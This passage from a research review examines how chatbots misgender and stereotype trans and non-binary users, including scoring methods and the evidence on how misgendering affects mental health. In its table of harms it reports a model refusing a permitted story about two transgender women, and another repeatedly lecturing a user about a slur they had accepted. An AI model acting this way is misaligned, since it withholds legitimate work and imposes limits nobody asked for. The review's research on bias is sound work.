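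Newer models probably make that last mistake less often. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 Reddit comments containing "they" and had people and more than 40 model set-ups label the word as meaning a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time, against 86.2 per cent for the majority vote of the human participants. This November 2026 result only covers reading, and a model can correctly link "they" to Mr. Jackson but still write "he" in the next sentence. There seem to be no comparable tests of how the chatbots of late 2026 write about people.

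### Whether the scoring is right

Most of these studies score outputs automatically because nobody can read millions of them. Ovalle and colleagues compared the first pronoun in each continuation with the one in the opening. They also had three crowdworkers judge each of 1,200 continuations. Automatic scoring agreed with the majority of crowdworkers in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was about 0.55 for two models and 0.84 for the third. The third model often repeated its opening, which may have made it easier to score.

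The human judges were also an imperfect standard. The crowdworkers mislabelled neopronouns 45 per cent of the time before a short training exercise and 17 per cent of the time after it.

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, examined whether fill-in-the-blank tests and continuations measure the same thing. They converted three existing test sets so that they could run each item both ways on six open models. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2 per cent of items, and on 24.2 per cent of those with "xe". On the *MISGENDERED* items the correlation was close to zero, partly because nearly all the results were the same, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, a good fill-in-the-blank score is weak evidence about what a model will write on its own, so the continuation and rewriting results deserve more weight for chatbots.

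Two of the researchers then labelled 2,400 continuations by hand. On a sample that both had labelled, they agreed on pronouns 96 per cent of the time, and the automatic method often fell short of that. It missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and couldn't tell whether a new pronoun referred to someone else. Those errors push the score in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel out in an average, but not for an individual output.

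A count of wrong pronouns would miss two other problems. Some models produced "Elizabeth is a girl" even when given he/him/his as Elizabeth's pronouns. Some avoided pronouns and kept repeating the name, which one large Llama model did especially with "xe". A single mention without a pronoun is unremarkable, but a non-binary user may notice if the chatbot uses pronouns for everyone except them.

Language models are of limited use as judges of misgendering. Kotek and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify the pronouns in the *ProText* outputs and compared its labels with human ones. When it labelled an output as having no pronoun for the main person, it was right only 43 per cent of the time, often because the text also mentioned a second person. The team therefore checked all the labels by hand, which makes their rates more trustworthy than most but limits how many models can be tested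 this way.

### How small rates add up

Even a low error rate can produce frequent misgendering, because a text about a person usually contains many pronouns. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 3 per cent chance of getting each pronoun wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting 20 pronouns right is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, so a biography with 20 pronouns has about a 46 per cent chance of containing at least one error. With five pronouns, the chance of an error is about 14 per cent.

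Errors are unlikely to be independent. Subramonian and colleagues found that models tended to be more consistent when the correct pronoun had appeared one more time earlier in the text, and a model that starts with the wrong pronoun may well keep using it. This clustering makes an error-free text more likely than calculated, but a text that does contain errors may be wrong throughout. A reader would experience ten wrong pronouns in one letter differently from one in each of ten letters, although the average error rate is the same.

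The *ProText* figure can't replace the 3 per cent either, because it counts texts, not single pronouns. With a per-text rate, the chance of seeing an error grows with each text requested. If, again as an illustration, 3 per cent of rewritten texts contained an error and errors were independent, someone who asked for 20 rewrites would have the same 46 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

### Third parties and users

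Nearly all of these tests concern someone in a text, such as Aamari, Casey or the social worker, but the claim that chatbots harm trans users is often about how the chatbot treats the person typing. The results apply quite well when a user asks for a third-person text about themselves. For example, a trans woman who states her pronouns and asks for a short biography is setting much the same task as the continuation tests. But the results apply poorly to ordinary conversation in English, where the chatbot rarely needs a third-person pronoun for the user.

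The hunter's message and the wedding message are closer to the case at issue, but they turned up by chance in a study designed for something else and cannot be used to estimate how often models misgender trans users.

Voice models provide another partial test. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, played recordings to three open models and asked them to describe the speaker's voice and age, which often produces a gendered phrase like "in her twenties". The models mostly chose the pronoun that matched the gender listed for the speaker, although the oldest model tended to avoid pronouns for women. When asked directly for the speaker's gender, the best model, Qwen3-Omni, matched the listed gender 99.9 per cent of the time.

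As in the earlier voice tests, the results don't separate out trans speakers, so that accuracy may not extend to them. When the researchers retrained the models to stop detecting gender from voice, two of the three used the wrong pronouns more often, presumably because they were guessing.

None of these studies counts deadnames, and none follows trans or non-binary people through their own conversations. Researchers therefore don't know how many users a chatbot misgenders in a month, or how often it misgenders any one of them. To estimate this, they would need real conversations from people who have told them their gender, name and pronouns, and a count of the replies in which the chatbot had reason to use them.

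## Responses that use the right pronouns but stereotype trans people

A chatbot can call a trans man "he" throughout and still treat everything he asks as a question about being trans. Ungless and colleagues worked with trans and non-binary people to draw up a list of harms, more than half of which concern how models portray them. Counting wrong pronouns would mostly miss these harms.

### What trans and non-binary people object to

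The researchers first looked for problems themselves by prompting models, reading a Reddit forum for trans and non-binary people, and searching WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then surveyed 120 trans and non-binary people in the United States. Finally, 20 experts from the community met in five workshops, and the participants in each sorted the harms into their own scheme. The researchers merged the schemes and fitted them into five categories from an earlier classification of the harms that algorithms cause.

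| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Portraying a group as inferior, abnormal or absent | A model refused to write a story about two transgender women, on the grounds that it shouldn't write anything sexually suggestive |
| Interpersonal | Risks to safety and mental wellbeing | A model uses someone's deadname, which outs them at work |
| Quality of service | A product that works worse for the group | A user taking oestrogen said they didn't mind a certain slur, and the model kept reminding them that it was derogatory |
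| Social system | Large-scale effects on information, culture and politics | A model repeats the unfounded figure that trans women of colour live to 35 on average |
| Allocative | Loss of work, housing, care or other resources | Replies that dwell on dysphoria leave out where to find support |

The refused story and the reminders about the slur are real cases. The other three are consequences participants feared, and the workshops could not show how common they are.

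Several items on the list are identity-based assumptions, or close to them. Participants worried that models would dwell on a person's gender identity, transition, or bad experiences. One expert objected to equating being trans with having dysphoria. Another wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". Of the 104 people who answered a survey question about creative writing, 59 thought a trans character's transition should be the explicit focus less than half the time, and five thought it should be the focus more than half the time.

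There is nothing wrong with a story about a trans man coming out to his parents, and some users want exactly that, but it becomes a problem when a model writes that story nearly every time. Ungless and colleagues call this a distributional harm, in contrast to a pointwise harm such as a slur, which is harmful even once. A user who asks for one story may never notice this kind of harm, so a study has to collect many replies to detect it.

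In a small trial, the researchers gave five models 972 creative writing prompts about people with 36 identities. No model focused on transition in more than 20 per cent of its texts about transgender people. All except Claude Sonnet dwelt more often on bad experiences of gender. Gemini Pro graded all the texts, including its own, and people checked only about 2 per cent of the grades, so the trial is weak evidence about which model is best.

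Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, looked for the same narrowing in everyday situations. They had four open models play one side of conversations involving, for example, a landlord, a doctor or a friend, and varied the identity of the person concerned. In one set-up, the model plays a doctor, and the instructions describe the patient as a trans woman or a straight man. The patient says only "Hi, doctor," so the model has to choose the topic.

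The models focused disproportionately on sexual health or medical transition with queer patients, but covered a broader range of health topics with other patients. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which health staff ask trans patients about their gender or transition when their complaint is unrelated to either. Across situations, the models also mentioned pronouns more often with queer people, sometimes to reassure them that others would respect theirs. Even well-meant comments about pronouns can therefore be part of an excessive focus on identity.

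The team removed the identity terms from a sample of texts and asked LGBTQ+ readers to guess whether the person portrayed was queer. From these guesses, it estimated that 38 per cent of Gemma's texts about queer people, and 74 per cent of Llama's, still contained a clear sign that the person was queer.

These figures aren't specific to trans people, because eight of the 20 queer identities were gay, lesbian or "queer". The models' recommendation letters for students had many more topics in common across identities, so mentioning an identity doesn't always narrow the text.

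### How models explain a trans person's distress

Role play is an unusual use of a chatbot, but many people tell chatbots about their troubles. The reply that attributed "gender dysphoria" to a suicidal writer who had never mentioned it comes from an experiment by Goel and colleagues. They collected about 250,000 replies to measure how often this happens.

They started with 1,307 English social media posts. Of these, 654 expressed suicidal thoughts, 500 were about self-harm, and 153 described loneliness or a lack of love without any suicidal content. None mentioned the writer's gender identity, sexual orientation, race, religion, disability or immigration status. The researchers made 16 versions of each post. One was the original, and the others each began with an added sentence:

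- nine named a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant)
- four named a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian)
- two named an occupation (student or teacher)

Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions. The plain set asked for a kind and helpful reply. The other, which the team developed with a clinician, told the model to assess the suicide risk first and then follow set steps for that level of risk. Since the rest of the post stayed the same, any systematic difference between the replies to "I'm trans" and "I'm cisgender" must come from that sentence.

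The opening sentence made little difference to how safely the models responded. Under the plain instructions, they refused to help or failed to engage with an average of 6.1 per cent of the suicidal posts that began with "I'm trans" and 6.2 per cent of those that began with "I'm cisgender". Each model also recognised suicide risk and provided crisis contacts at nearly the same rate for marginalised identities overall as for majority ones.

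The models differed more in how they explained the distress. GPT-5-nano judged whether each reply presumed or suggested that the writer's identity was a cause. One of the researchers checked 50 of these judgments and disagreed with one. The table gives the percentage of replies to suicidal posts that GPT-5-nano judged to do this.

| Model | "I'm trans" | "I'm cisgender" | No added sentence | "I'm trans", clinical instructions |
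|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The average rate across the six models for "I'm trans" under the plain instructions was 3.5 per cent for suicidal posts, 5.7 per cent for self-harm posts and 8.6 per cent for posts about loneliness. For "I'm cisgender" it never exceeded 0.2 per cent. Among the marginalised identities, only "immigrant" had higher rates than "trans". The rate may be lower for suicidal posts because a reply focused on keeping someone safe has less room for explanations.

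The judge flagged 1.7 per cent of Gemini's replies even when no sentence disclosing the writer's identity had been added, so differences of less than a percentage point, like Llama's, could be noise. Gemini's and Qwen's differences are too large to be noise. Most of the six models are small or older, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, a more recent commercial model, had the second-highest rate, so the problem isn't limited to models that few people use.

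The models seem more likely to attribute distress to being trans than to being a student, whatever the post is about. Averaged across models, 0.5 per cent of replies or fewer blamed the distress on being a student, although studying is a common source of stress. The test may invite the mistake, because people usually mention what they think is relevant, and a friend who read "I'm trans" at the top of a message might also connect it with what follows. But the same reasoning applies to "I'm a student".

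Goel and colleagues call this pattern compassionate othering. The term comes from a study of medical students who wrote sympathetically about refugee patients but saw them mainly through the hardship they presumed refugees had suffered. The sympathetic tone can make the assumption hard to notice. One writer in the experiment was worried about rent, and the reply to the "I'm White" version mentioned "financial worries". In the reply to the "I'm an immigrant" version, the same sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead. In that sentence, the model replaced a cause the writer had mentioned with one they hadn't.

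Such a reply might even score well on a test of empathy, since some measures give credit for interpreting what a person is going through. A developer who looked only at empathy scores could then think the model had improved for trans users when it was just guessing more often.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) also found that disclosing an LGBTQ+ identity led LLMs to make more unsupported assumptions and occasionally use stereotypes, although their replies were about as complete and supportive as before. Participants interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said that ChatGPT portrayed a non-binary person only in terms of a struggle over gender.

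The percentages from Goel and colleagues cover only the assumption that identity causes distress, and only in the first reply, so they don't measure whether a model drops that explanation when the user objects. Real users also mention being trans in other ways, perhaps halfway through a long message about a partner, and the rates could be higher or lower in those cases.

### Questions about trans people in general

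Chatbots also describe trans people as a group when asked about them. For *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (2025), Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues put questions from the question-and-answer site Quora to two models and read the answers closely, drawing on their own knowledge of the trans community. They used 825 questions with ChatGPT and Llama in late 2023, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026).

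Most of the questions were hostile to trans people, but most of the answers were supportive. About 12 per cent were openly transphobic. The models did well on simple matters, such as how to use they/them pronouns, and worse on complicated ones, especially medical questions.

Many of the supportive answers still contained outdated or contentious claims about trans people. Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, says a model might acknowledge the evidence for gender-affirming care and then add that people have a right to disagree. She compares the models to "poorly informed allies."

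The cisgender members of the team sometimes missed hostile content that the trans members noticed, and the trans members didn't always agree with each other. This makes the subtler problems hard to quantify. A single reader, or another language model acting as a judge, may well miss some of them, and the judge that Goel and colleagues used could have missed some too.

The researchers conclude that models should stop presenting "all sides" of questions about trans people, because doing so validates transphobia. The number of answers that count as biased therefore depends partly on which questions the reader considers settled. Trans people don't necessarily want a chatbot to leave out the other side. When Ungless and colleagues surveyed people about how models should handle polarising topics such as access to toilets, the most common answer was to present both sides but endorse the one that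 supports trans people.

QueerAF, a British LGBTQ+ news outlet, tested more recent models in 2026. Parsons (2026) reports in *Revealed* that the researcher Chloe Turner compiled 168 questions from readers' questions and concerns, covering history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each answered all 168, and 94 per cent of the 504 answers used at least one legal or medical term.

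This figure is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because an answer needed only one term to count and many of the questions were already about law or medicine. One of the four invented people Turner used for the test, a mother called Maureen, wants to know whether her trans child's school can decide which toilets the child uses. An answer that left out the law would be of little use to her. Parsons also treats "biological" and "psychological" as medical language, but a model would probably use both words to explain why some people are left-handed. To find out whether models medicalise trans people in particular, the outlet would have needed to ask similar questions about another group.

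In QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), the analyst Kyle Taylor writes that someone who asks what "non-binary" means might get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. Such an answer addresses a legal dispute rather than the identity the person asked about. The article reports that the outlet rated four in five answers fully accurate and that two-thirds contained nothing acutely harmful.

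QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) says the outlet had strongly suspected that the models would give largely transphobic information. It presents the results alongside a membership drive and a stricter policy against using AI. QueerAF had an interest in finding a problem, which makes the favourable results more credible and the 94 per cent figure less so.

Both studies are about how models describe trans people to anyone who asks, including parents like Maureen. A trans user who reads such an answer may feel that the chatbot is treating them as a controversy, but neither study tested this.

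### When a person's identity is relevant

One reply to these criticisms is that being trans is often relevant, and not only because of stigma. Transition can involve hormones and surgery that affect a person's health. A chatbot that ignored all this to avoid stereotyping would also fail its users.

Trans patients complain that human doctors make both mistakes. In *Transgender and Gender Nonconforming in Emergency Departments*, patients reported that staff generally didn't seem to know when a trans person's medical history mattered. One patient said the doctor hadn't been able to consider how "my female history and male hormones" might affect the problem. In *Experiences of transgender persons in accessing routine healthcare services in India*, patients described doctors so curious about gender that their questions took over the appointment. One transmasculine person said every visit was like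 giving "a gender-sexuality session".

The experiment by Goel and colleagues also shows that a model can overcorrect. The clinical instructions nearly eliminated the unsupported explanations, but they also reduced attention to identity in general. Under the plain instructions, 19 per cent of replies to the suicidal posts that began with "I'm trans" included a resource for people with that identity. For LGBTQ+ writers this was often the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline, two American crisis services. Offering a phone number assumes nothing about why the person is suffering, and anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. Goel and colleagues say they are not arguing for replies that ignore identity.

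Users may also disagree about the same reply. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Carik and colleagues (2026) showed autistic people the advice that models gave when a user disclosed being autistic. One participant felt it implied "the person is broken", while others liked that it was more specific and gave them concrete things to do. Some admitted the stereotypes were occasionally true of them. The study was about autism, but trans users could easily be just as divided.

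These points are good reasons not to ignore identity, but they don't justify telling a particular person that their identity is the cause of their distress. Suppose, for illustration, that stigma is a major cause of distress for half of the trans people who tell a chatbot they feel low. The chatbot would fail half of them whether it always blamed stigma or never raised it. Asking the person works for both groups. Psychiatrists do something similar in the Cultural Formulation Interview, where they ask patients how they explain their own problems.

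Goel and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it explains the distress. Suppose a trans man writes that he has slept badly since a new manager started at work. If the chatbot replies that living with gender dysphoria is exhausting, it makes an assumption based on his identity. If it asks how the manager treats him, he can bring up transphobia or an impossible workload. If he has already said that the manager keeps using his deadname, the chatbot should discuss that, because he made the connection himself. If he asks whether a sleeping pill is safe with testosterone, his hormone treatment is relevant regardless of how he feels about being trans.

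In each of the acceptable replies, the man's trans identity is relevant only because of something he has said or a medical fact that affects the answer. Ghosal and colleagues propose a looser standard, under which a model may treat queer people differently where their experiences have been documented to differ from other people's. This standard works for fiction and general information. If trans employees face more discrimination than others, a model asked for 100 stories about trans employees can reasonably include more discrimination. But the model can't infer from the same statistic what happened to the man who can't sleep.

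Asking can also be a burden. If a chatbot asked in every conversation whether being trans was related to the problem, trans users would be in much the same position as the patients in India, who had to discuss their gender whatever they had come in for. The question is worth asking when the answer would change the advice, which it might for the man with the new manager but wouldn't for someone with a broken arm.

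## How being misgendered leads to distress and dysphoria

Nearly all research on how misgendering affects trans and non-binary people is about misgendering by other people, such as relatives, colleagues, health staff and strangers. Researchers usually explain the effects with minority stress theory.

### From a wrong pronoun to distress

In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, 39 per cent of respondents were in psychological distress when surveyed, compared with 5 per cent of the general population. Minority stress theory is one possible explanation for gaps like this. The psychologist Ilan Meyer developed the theory for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, arguing that their higher rates of mental health problems come from living with stigma.

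Hendricks and Testa adapted Meyer's minority stress theory for trans people in 2012, because they meet some kinds of stigma that his version didn't cover. Testa and colleagues published a questionnaire based on the adapted theory in 2015. Flynn and Smith (2021), in *Interactions between blending and identity concealment*, describe one of the additions, non-affirmation, in which other people fail to affirm someone's gender identity by using the wrong pronoun, title or name. In the adapted theory, misgendering is therefore a source of stress in its own right, alongside violence and discrimination.

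The theory separates outside events like these from inner reactions to them. *Expecting Rejection*, by Rood, Reisner and colleagues, examines one such reaction, the expectation of being rejected by others, because researchers had paid much less attention to inner reactions than to events.

Suppose a trans man called Leo is collecting a prescription, and the pharmacist tells a colleague that "she" is waiting. Leo feels that the pharmacist hasn't seen who he is. A week later, at the bank, he expects it to happen again. He lowers his voice, says as little as possible and listens for the pronoun. The clerk calls him "sir", but Leo still leaves tense and tired. In the theory's terms, an outside event led him to expect misgendering, the expectation made him vigilant, and the vigilance is stressful even when nobody misgenders him.

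Trans people describe several of these steps. For *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone*, Mangwegape, Manyedi and Molato (2024) interviewed 15 people in Botswana, one of whom described being "always cautious" to avoid being misgendered. In *I Owe No One Any Gender Performance*, an American survey by Goldbach, Knutson and colleagues (2023), one person who had been misgendered almost every day said they "over presented as masculine to try and compensate". Another said that correcting people never seemed worth it, but that staying quiet meant putting up with the wrong words and feeling guilty about not educating anyone.

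The evidence is less clear on whether concealing one's identity adds to distress. Flynn and Smith analysed the answers of 9,769 non-binary people in the US Transgender Survey, which asked what they did when others assumed they were a man or a woman. Those who usually let the assumption stand were slightly less distressed, averaging 13.1 on a scale from 0 to 24, against 13.6 for those who sometimes or always corrected people. If concealment adds stress, the opposite would be expected, but those who corrected people had also experienced more harassment and violence, which may explain the difference.

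The paper also reports an impossible standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. It gives 12.2, but with an overall mean of 13.4 on a scale from 0 to 24, the maximum is about 11.9. Some answers were probably miscoded, so a difference of half a point means very little.

### How social situations set off dysphoria

In *Every Time I Get Gendered Male, I Feel a Pain*, Galupo, Pulice-Farrow and Lindley (2020) asked 610 trans people to describe in writing how they experienced dysphoria in social situations. Participants described an outside trigger, then an inner response to it, and often an interruption of what they were doing with other people. For some, transition had changed how they experienced dysphoria.

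Galupo and colleagues suggest treating dysphoria as one of the inner reactions in the minority stress model. On this view, misgendering can set off dysphoria, which then contributes to more general distress such as anxiety or low mood. Consistent with this, Pease, Le and Iwamoto report in *Minority stress pandemic stress and mental health among gender diverse young adults* that young adults who had experienced more transphobic discrimination had more dysphoria and more trouble managing their emotions, and that both were associated with greater distress. But the same associations would appear if distress made people more sensitive to discrimination.

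Goldbach and colleagues asked 364 trans and non-binary people an open question about the causes of dysphoria, one group before the COVID-19 pandemic and another during it. They sorted the answers into 12 domains, some of which were not triggers, such as things that protect against dysphoria. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned each of the more common triggers.

| Domain | What people mentioned | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
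|---|---|---|---|
| Gender congruence | The body, the voice, dealings with strangers and acquaintances | 38% | 40% |
| Binary gender norms | Pressure to pass as cisgender, or to be a man or a woman | 28% | 21% |
| Systems and structures | Politics, media, religion, education | 20% | 19% |
| Language | Wrong pronouns, deadnames, titles, documents | 17% | 22% |
| Safety | Feeling threatened, deciding whether to correct people | 9% | 13% |
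| Close relationships | Rejection by family, friends or partners | 9% | 10% |
| Transition care | Cost, access, uninformed health staff | 6% | 16% |

About one in five participants mentioned language without being asked about it specifically. One non-binary participant was out only to friends, so their parents and strangers called them a woman. The participant said this was "not out of malice", but it still gave them "great social dysphoria".

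These percentages don't show how many people are affected by misgendering. The question was about any "other" important factors, and it came straight after a set of questions about social triggers. Those questions may have prompted some people to mention social causes they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Others may have left out misgendering because they had just answered a question about it. The most common domain also combines distress about the body and about encounters with strangers, so the study can't show which of the two matters more.

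The link between misgendering and dysphoria is also partly a matter of definition, because many people experience the hurt of hearing "that lady" as dysphoria. It would be more informative to find that misgendering also increases distress about the body, or that the distress outlasts the encounter. Neither study recruited participants through clinics, and neither tested whether misgendering leads anyone to meet the diagnostic criteria for gender dysphoria.

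### Surveys of misgendering and chosen names

In the simplest quantitative studies, researchers ask trans people how often others misgender them and how they feel, then check whether the answers are correlated. In two early online surveys, with 115 and 134 participants, people who were misgendered more often had more negative feelings, felt less authentic and more stigmatised, and felt worse about their appearance. In the smaller survey, however, those who were misgendered more often had higher social self-esteem.

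Someone who is often misgendered may also be refused service or harassed, and any of these could be causing the distress. *Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people* compared three kinds of stress in young adults. Each was associated with greater distress when considered alone, but only invalidation of a person's identity was still associated with it in the adjusted analysis. This suggests that other mistreatment doesn't fully explain the link between misgendering and distress, although invalidation also includes other acts, such as telling someone that their gender is a phase.

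Studies of chosen names examine whether people do better when others use the right name. Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018), in *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms, Suicidal Ideation*, studied 129 trans young people. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Transgender youth, chosen name and mental health*, those who could use their chosen name at home, at school, at work and with friends had lower levels of severe depression, suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour.

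Russell and colleagues reasonably treat use of a young person's chosen name as a proxy for how far the people around them affirm their gender. But parents who use their son's chosen name probably also listen to him, defend him to his grandparents and drive him to appointments, so the study can't show how much of the benefit comes from the name.

A much larger study concerns official documents. *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* covered 22,286 people. Average distress, on the same 0-to-24 scale that Flynn and Smith used, was:

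- 7.0 among those whose documents all showed the right name or gender
- 9.7 among those with some such documents
- 12.2 among those with none

A gap of about five points is large, but these averages don't account for other differences between the groups. Changing every document takes money, time and a cooperative state government. Correct documents were still associated with less distress in an analysis that adjusted for poverty, family support, medical transition and several other factors. A passport with the wrong name can lead to misgendering at every airport, but it also causes practical trouble with employers and landlords, so this is indirect evidence about the effects of pronouns and names in speech.

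Some studies found no benefit from a new name. *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status in Children* (Morandini, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 357 young people with a diagnosis of gender dysphoria at a London clinic, 60 per cent of whom had changed their name at least partly. Changing it was not associated with clinician-assessed mood disorders, anxiety disorders or past suicide attempts. In *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes*, an Australian study of trans young people, those who had affirmed their gender socially, for instance with a new name or pronouns, scored no lower on a distress scale running from 10 to 50 than those who hadn't. Those who had changed their legal gender scored 2.7 points lower than those who hadn't, and those who had transitioned medically scored 1.6 points lower.

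These results count against the idea that a new name by itself protects mental health. They are weaker evidence against the claim that misgendering is harmful, because they record what the young person did and not how other people responded. If a boy has told his whole school that he is called Adam and half of them still use his old name, he may hear it as a refusal every day, whereas a boy who has told nobody knows that people use his old name because they haven't heard the new one. The London clinicians also recorded only whether someone had a disorder, which would miss smaller changes in mood.

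### What diaries can show

All these surveys compare different people, who may differ in ways that nobody measured. A depressed person may notice every wrong pronoun, remember more of them months later and read hostility into a slip. Critics of research on microaggressions (brief everyday slights that may be unintentional) similarly attribute the poor mental health of people who report many slights to traits such as neuroticism.

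A diary study can answer part of this objection. Participants fill in a short questionnaire every day, so they don't have to remember events from months ago. Researchers can then compare each person's answers on different days. If Leo feels worse on days when someone calls him "she" than on other days, his personality can't explain the difference, because it is the same on both.

Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions experienced in the day-to-day lives*, asked 39 trans and non-binary people in the United Kingdom to record each evening for ten days which of 13 microaggressions had happened in the last 24 hours, and to rate their dysphoria, depression, anxiety and self-esteem. Most participants were white and non-binary, and more than half were students. Wrong pronouns made up 167 of the 246 reported incidents and occurred on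 34 per cent of days.

The list had two items about wrong pronouns. For each one a participant ticked, their dysphoria that day was 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.57). Wrong pronouns had no clear link to depression, anxiety or self-esteem on the same day. This suggests that an everyday error can affect dysphoria without measurably affecting mood.

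However, the pronoun result was exploratory. Doyle and colleagues made 20 same-day comparisons, testing five kinds of microaggression against four outcomes. They found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. When they counted all the microaggressions together, the same-day link to dysphoria was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also reported microaggressions and dysphoria in the same questionnaire, so a person who woke up dysphoric may have paid more attention to pronouns that day.

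To find out whether misgendering or distress comes first, researchers can check whether misgendering on one day predicts how people feel the next. Doyle and colleagues found no next-day effect for microaggressions as a whole and did not test pronouns separately. They argue that the effect of one incident may fade quickly while the burden of many builds up over months or years. This is possible, but ten days of diary entries are too few to test it.

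*Daily experiences of minority stress and mental health* (Puckett, Dyar and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from 167 people who completed surveys over 56 days. When people experienced non-affirmation of their gender, they had more negative and anxious feelings and fewer positive ones at the time. Non-affirmation also predicted more negative feelings the next day and more symptoms of anxiety and depression the next week. This larger study was much more likely to detect a small delayed effect, so its result deserves more weight than the lack of a delayed effect in Doyle and colleagues' data.

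Puckett and colleagues also looked at what might link non-affirmation to distress. When measured at the same time, non-affirmation was associated with more internalised stigma (accepting other people's low opinion of trans people), isolation and rumination (going over the same distressing thoughts again and again), and these were associated with worse mood. Over time, only isolation still linked non-affirmation to later mood or symptoms. The minority stress model predicts that inner reactions account for some of the effect, and the result for isolation is some of the better evidence that they do.

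Even a next-day effect doesn't prove the misgendering was the cause. Suppose Leo spends a weekend with parents who call him by his old name, criticise his job and argue about money. He may still feel low on Monday, and the diary would show the misgendering before the low mood whether or not it contributed. Doyle and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing all five kinds of microaggression together, so the other slights on their list don't explain the link between pronouns and dysphoria. Their analysis doesn't rule out the effects of events that weren't on the list, such as an argument about money.

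A randomised experiment could settle whether being misgendered causes distress, but nobody seems to have published one. Existing experiments tend to study the people who misgender others. In one set of three, for example, participants describing someone were more likely to use the wrong pronoun if that person had disclosed being trans.

Even so, misgendering by other people probably worsens many trans people's mood or dysphoria for a day or so. In the larger diary study, the misgendering came before the distress. Comparisons within the same person rule out stable personality traits as the explanation, and hundreds of trans people have described the effect in their own words. The size of the effect is much less certain, as is whether years of misgendering lead to lasting depression. Doyle and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled many studies of microaggressions against other minority groups,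 and the one for which they give an effect size found small associations with worse wellbeing.

### Who is affected more, and who less

In the US Transgender Survey, 49 per cent of non-binary people were in serious distress, compared with 35 per cent of trans women and men, according to *Comparing the health of non-binary and binary transgender adults*. Misgendering might be one reason for the difference. Most strangers will assume that a non-binary person is either a woman or a man, and both assumptions misgender them, whereas strangers who take a trans woman for a woman gender her correctly.

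Not being recognised as trans is therefore a mixed benefit for non-binary people. In Flynn and Smith's analysis, those who were rarely or never recognised as trans had experienced an average of 1.3 of the survey's six kinds of victimisation in the past year, against 1.7 for the rest. They were also slightly more distressed, though that comparison uses the same faulty distress scores. Flynn and Smith suggest that being taken for a man or a woman can feel like erasure, but note that some non-binary people say they aren't concerned with how others identify them.

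In the two early online surveys, trans men, trans women and genderqueer people differed in how often others misgendered them, but not reliably in how closely misgendering was linked to distress. Being misgendered more often therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each incident hurts more, though the surveys had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

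People early in transition probably have a harder time, because strangers misread their gender more often and relatives still misgender them out of habit. One participant in Goldbach and colleagues' study, who had finished hormone treatment and surgery, rarely felt dysphoria about their body and said that family, friends and colleagues got their gender right. In *Legal gender marker and name change*, Restar, Jin and colleagues found that trans people who had changed their legal name and gender marker reported being less upset by mistreatment over their gender, though people who feel secure may also be more likely to complete the legal process. A person whose gender almost everyone recognises may find it easier to dismiss a single misgendering as a mistake, but no diary study described here tested whether the same incident affects people differently at different stages of transition.

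It also matters who makes the error. Doyle and colleagues cite research in which slights from friends and partners did more harm than slights from strangers. In *The Gender Non-affirmation from Sexual Partners Scale*, 43 per cent of 1,463 trans and non-binary adults said a sexual partner had misgendered, disrespected, questioned or invalidated them in the previous six months. Unlike a stranger's error, a partner's can suggest that someone who knows them well doesn't believe them. Whether a machine's error resembles either is a separate question.

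How often someone is misgendered may matter as much as where the misgendering comes from. The participant who had tried to compensate by looking more masculine was no longer misgendered almost daily once the pandemic lockdown began. They started to dress less masculinely and found themselves "more resilient to the occasional misgendering".

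## What trans and non-binary people report when machines misgender them

A trans man may be hurt less when a chatbot calls him "she" than when a colleague does, because the chatbot has not looked at him and concluded that he is a woman. There are also reasons why it could hurt more. Much of what trans and non-binary people have told researchers about misgendering by machines concerns older technology, such as cameras that guess gender.

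### Machines compared with people

A person who uses the wrong pronoun may mean it as an insult, and even a slip can reveal how they see someone, whereas a chatbot produces a pronoun because its calculations made that word likely. Chats are also usually private, but when a shop assistant calls a customer "madam", everyone in the queue hears how to address them. Correcting a chatbot takes less courage because it won't take offence or need comforting afterwards.

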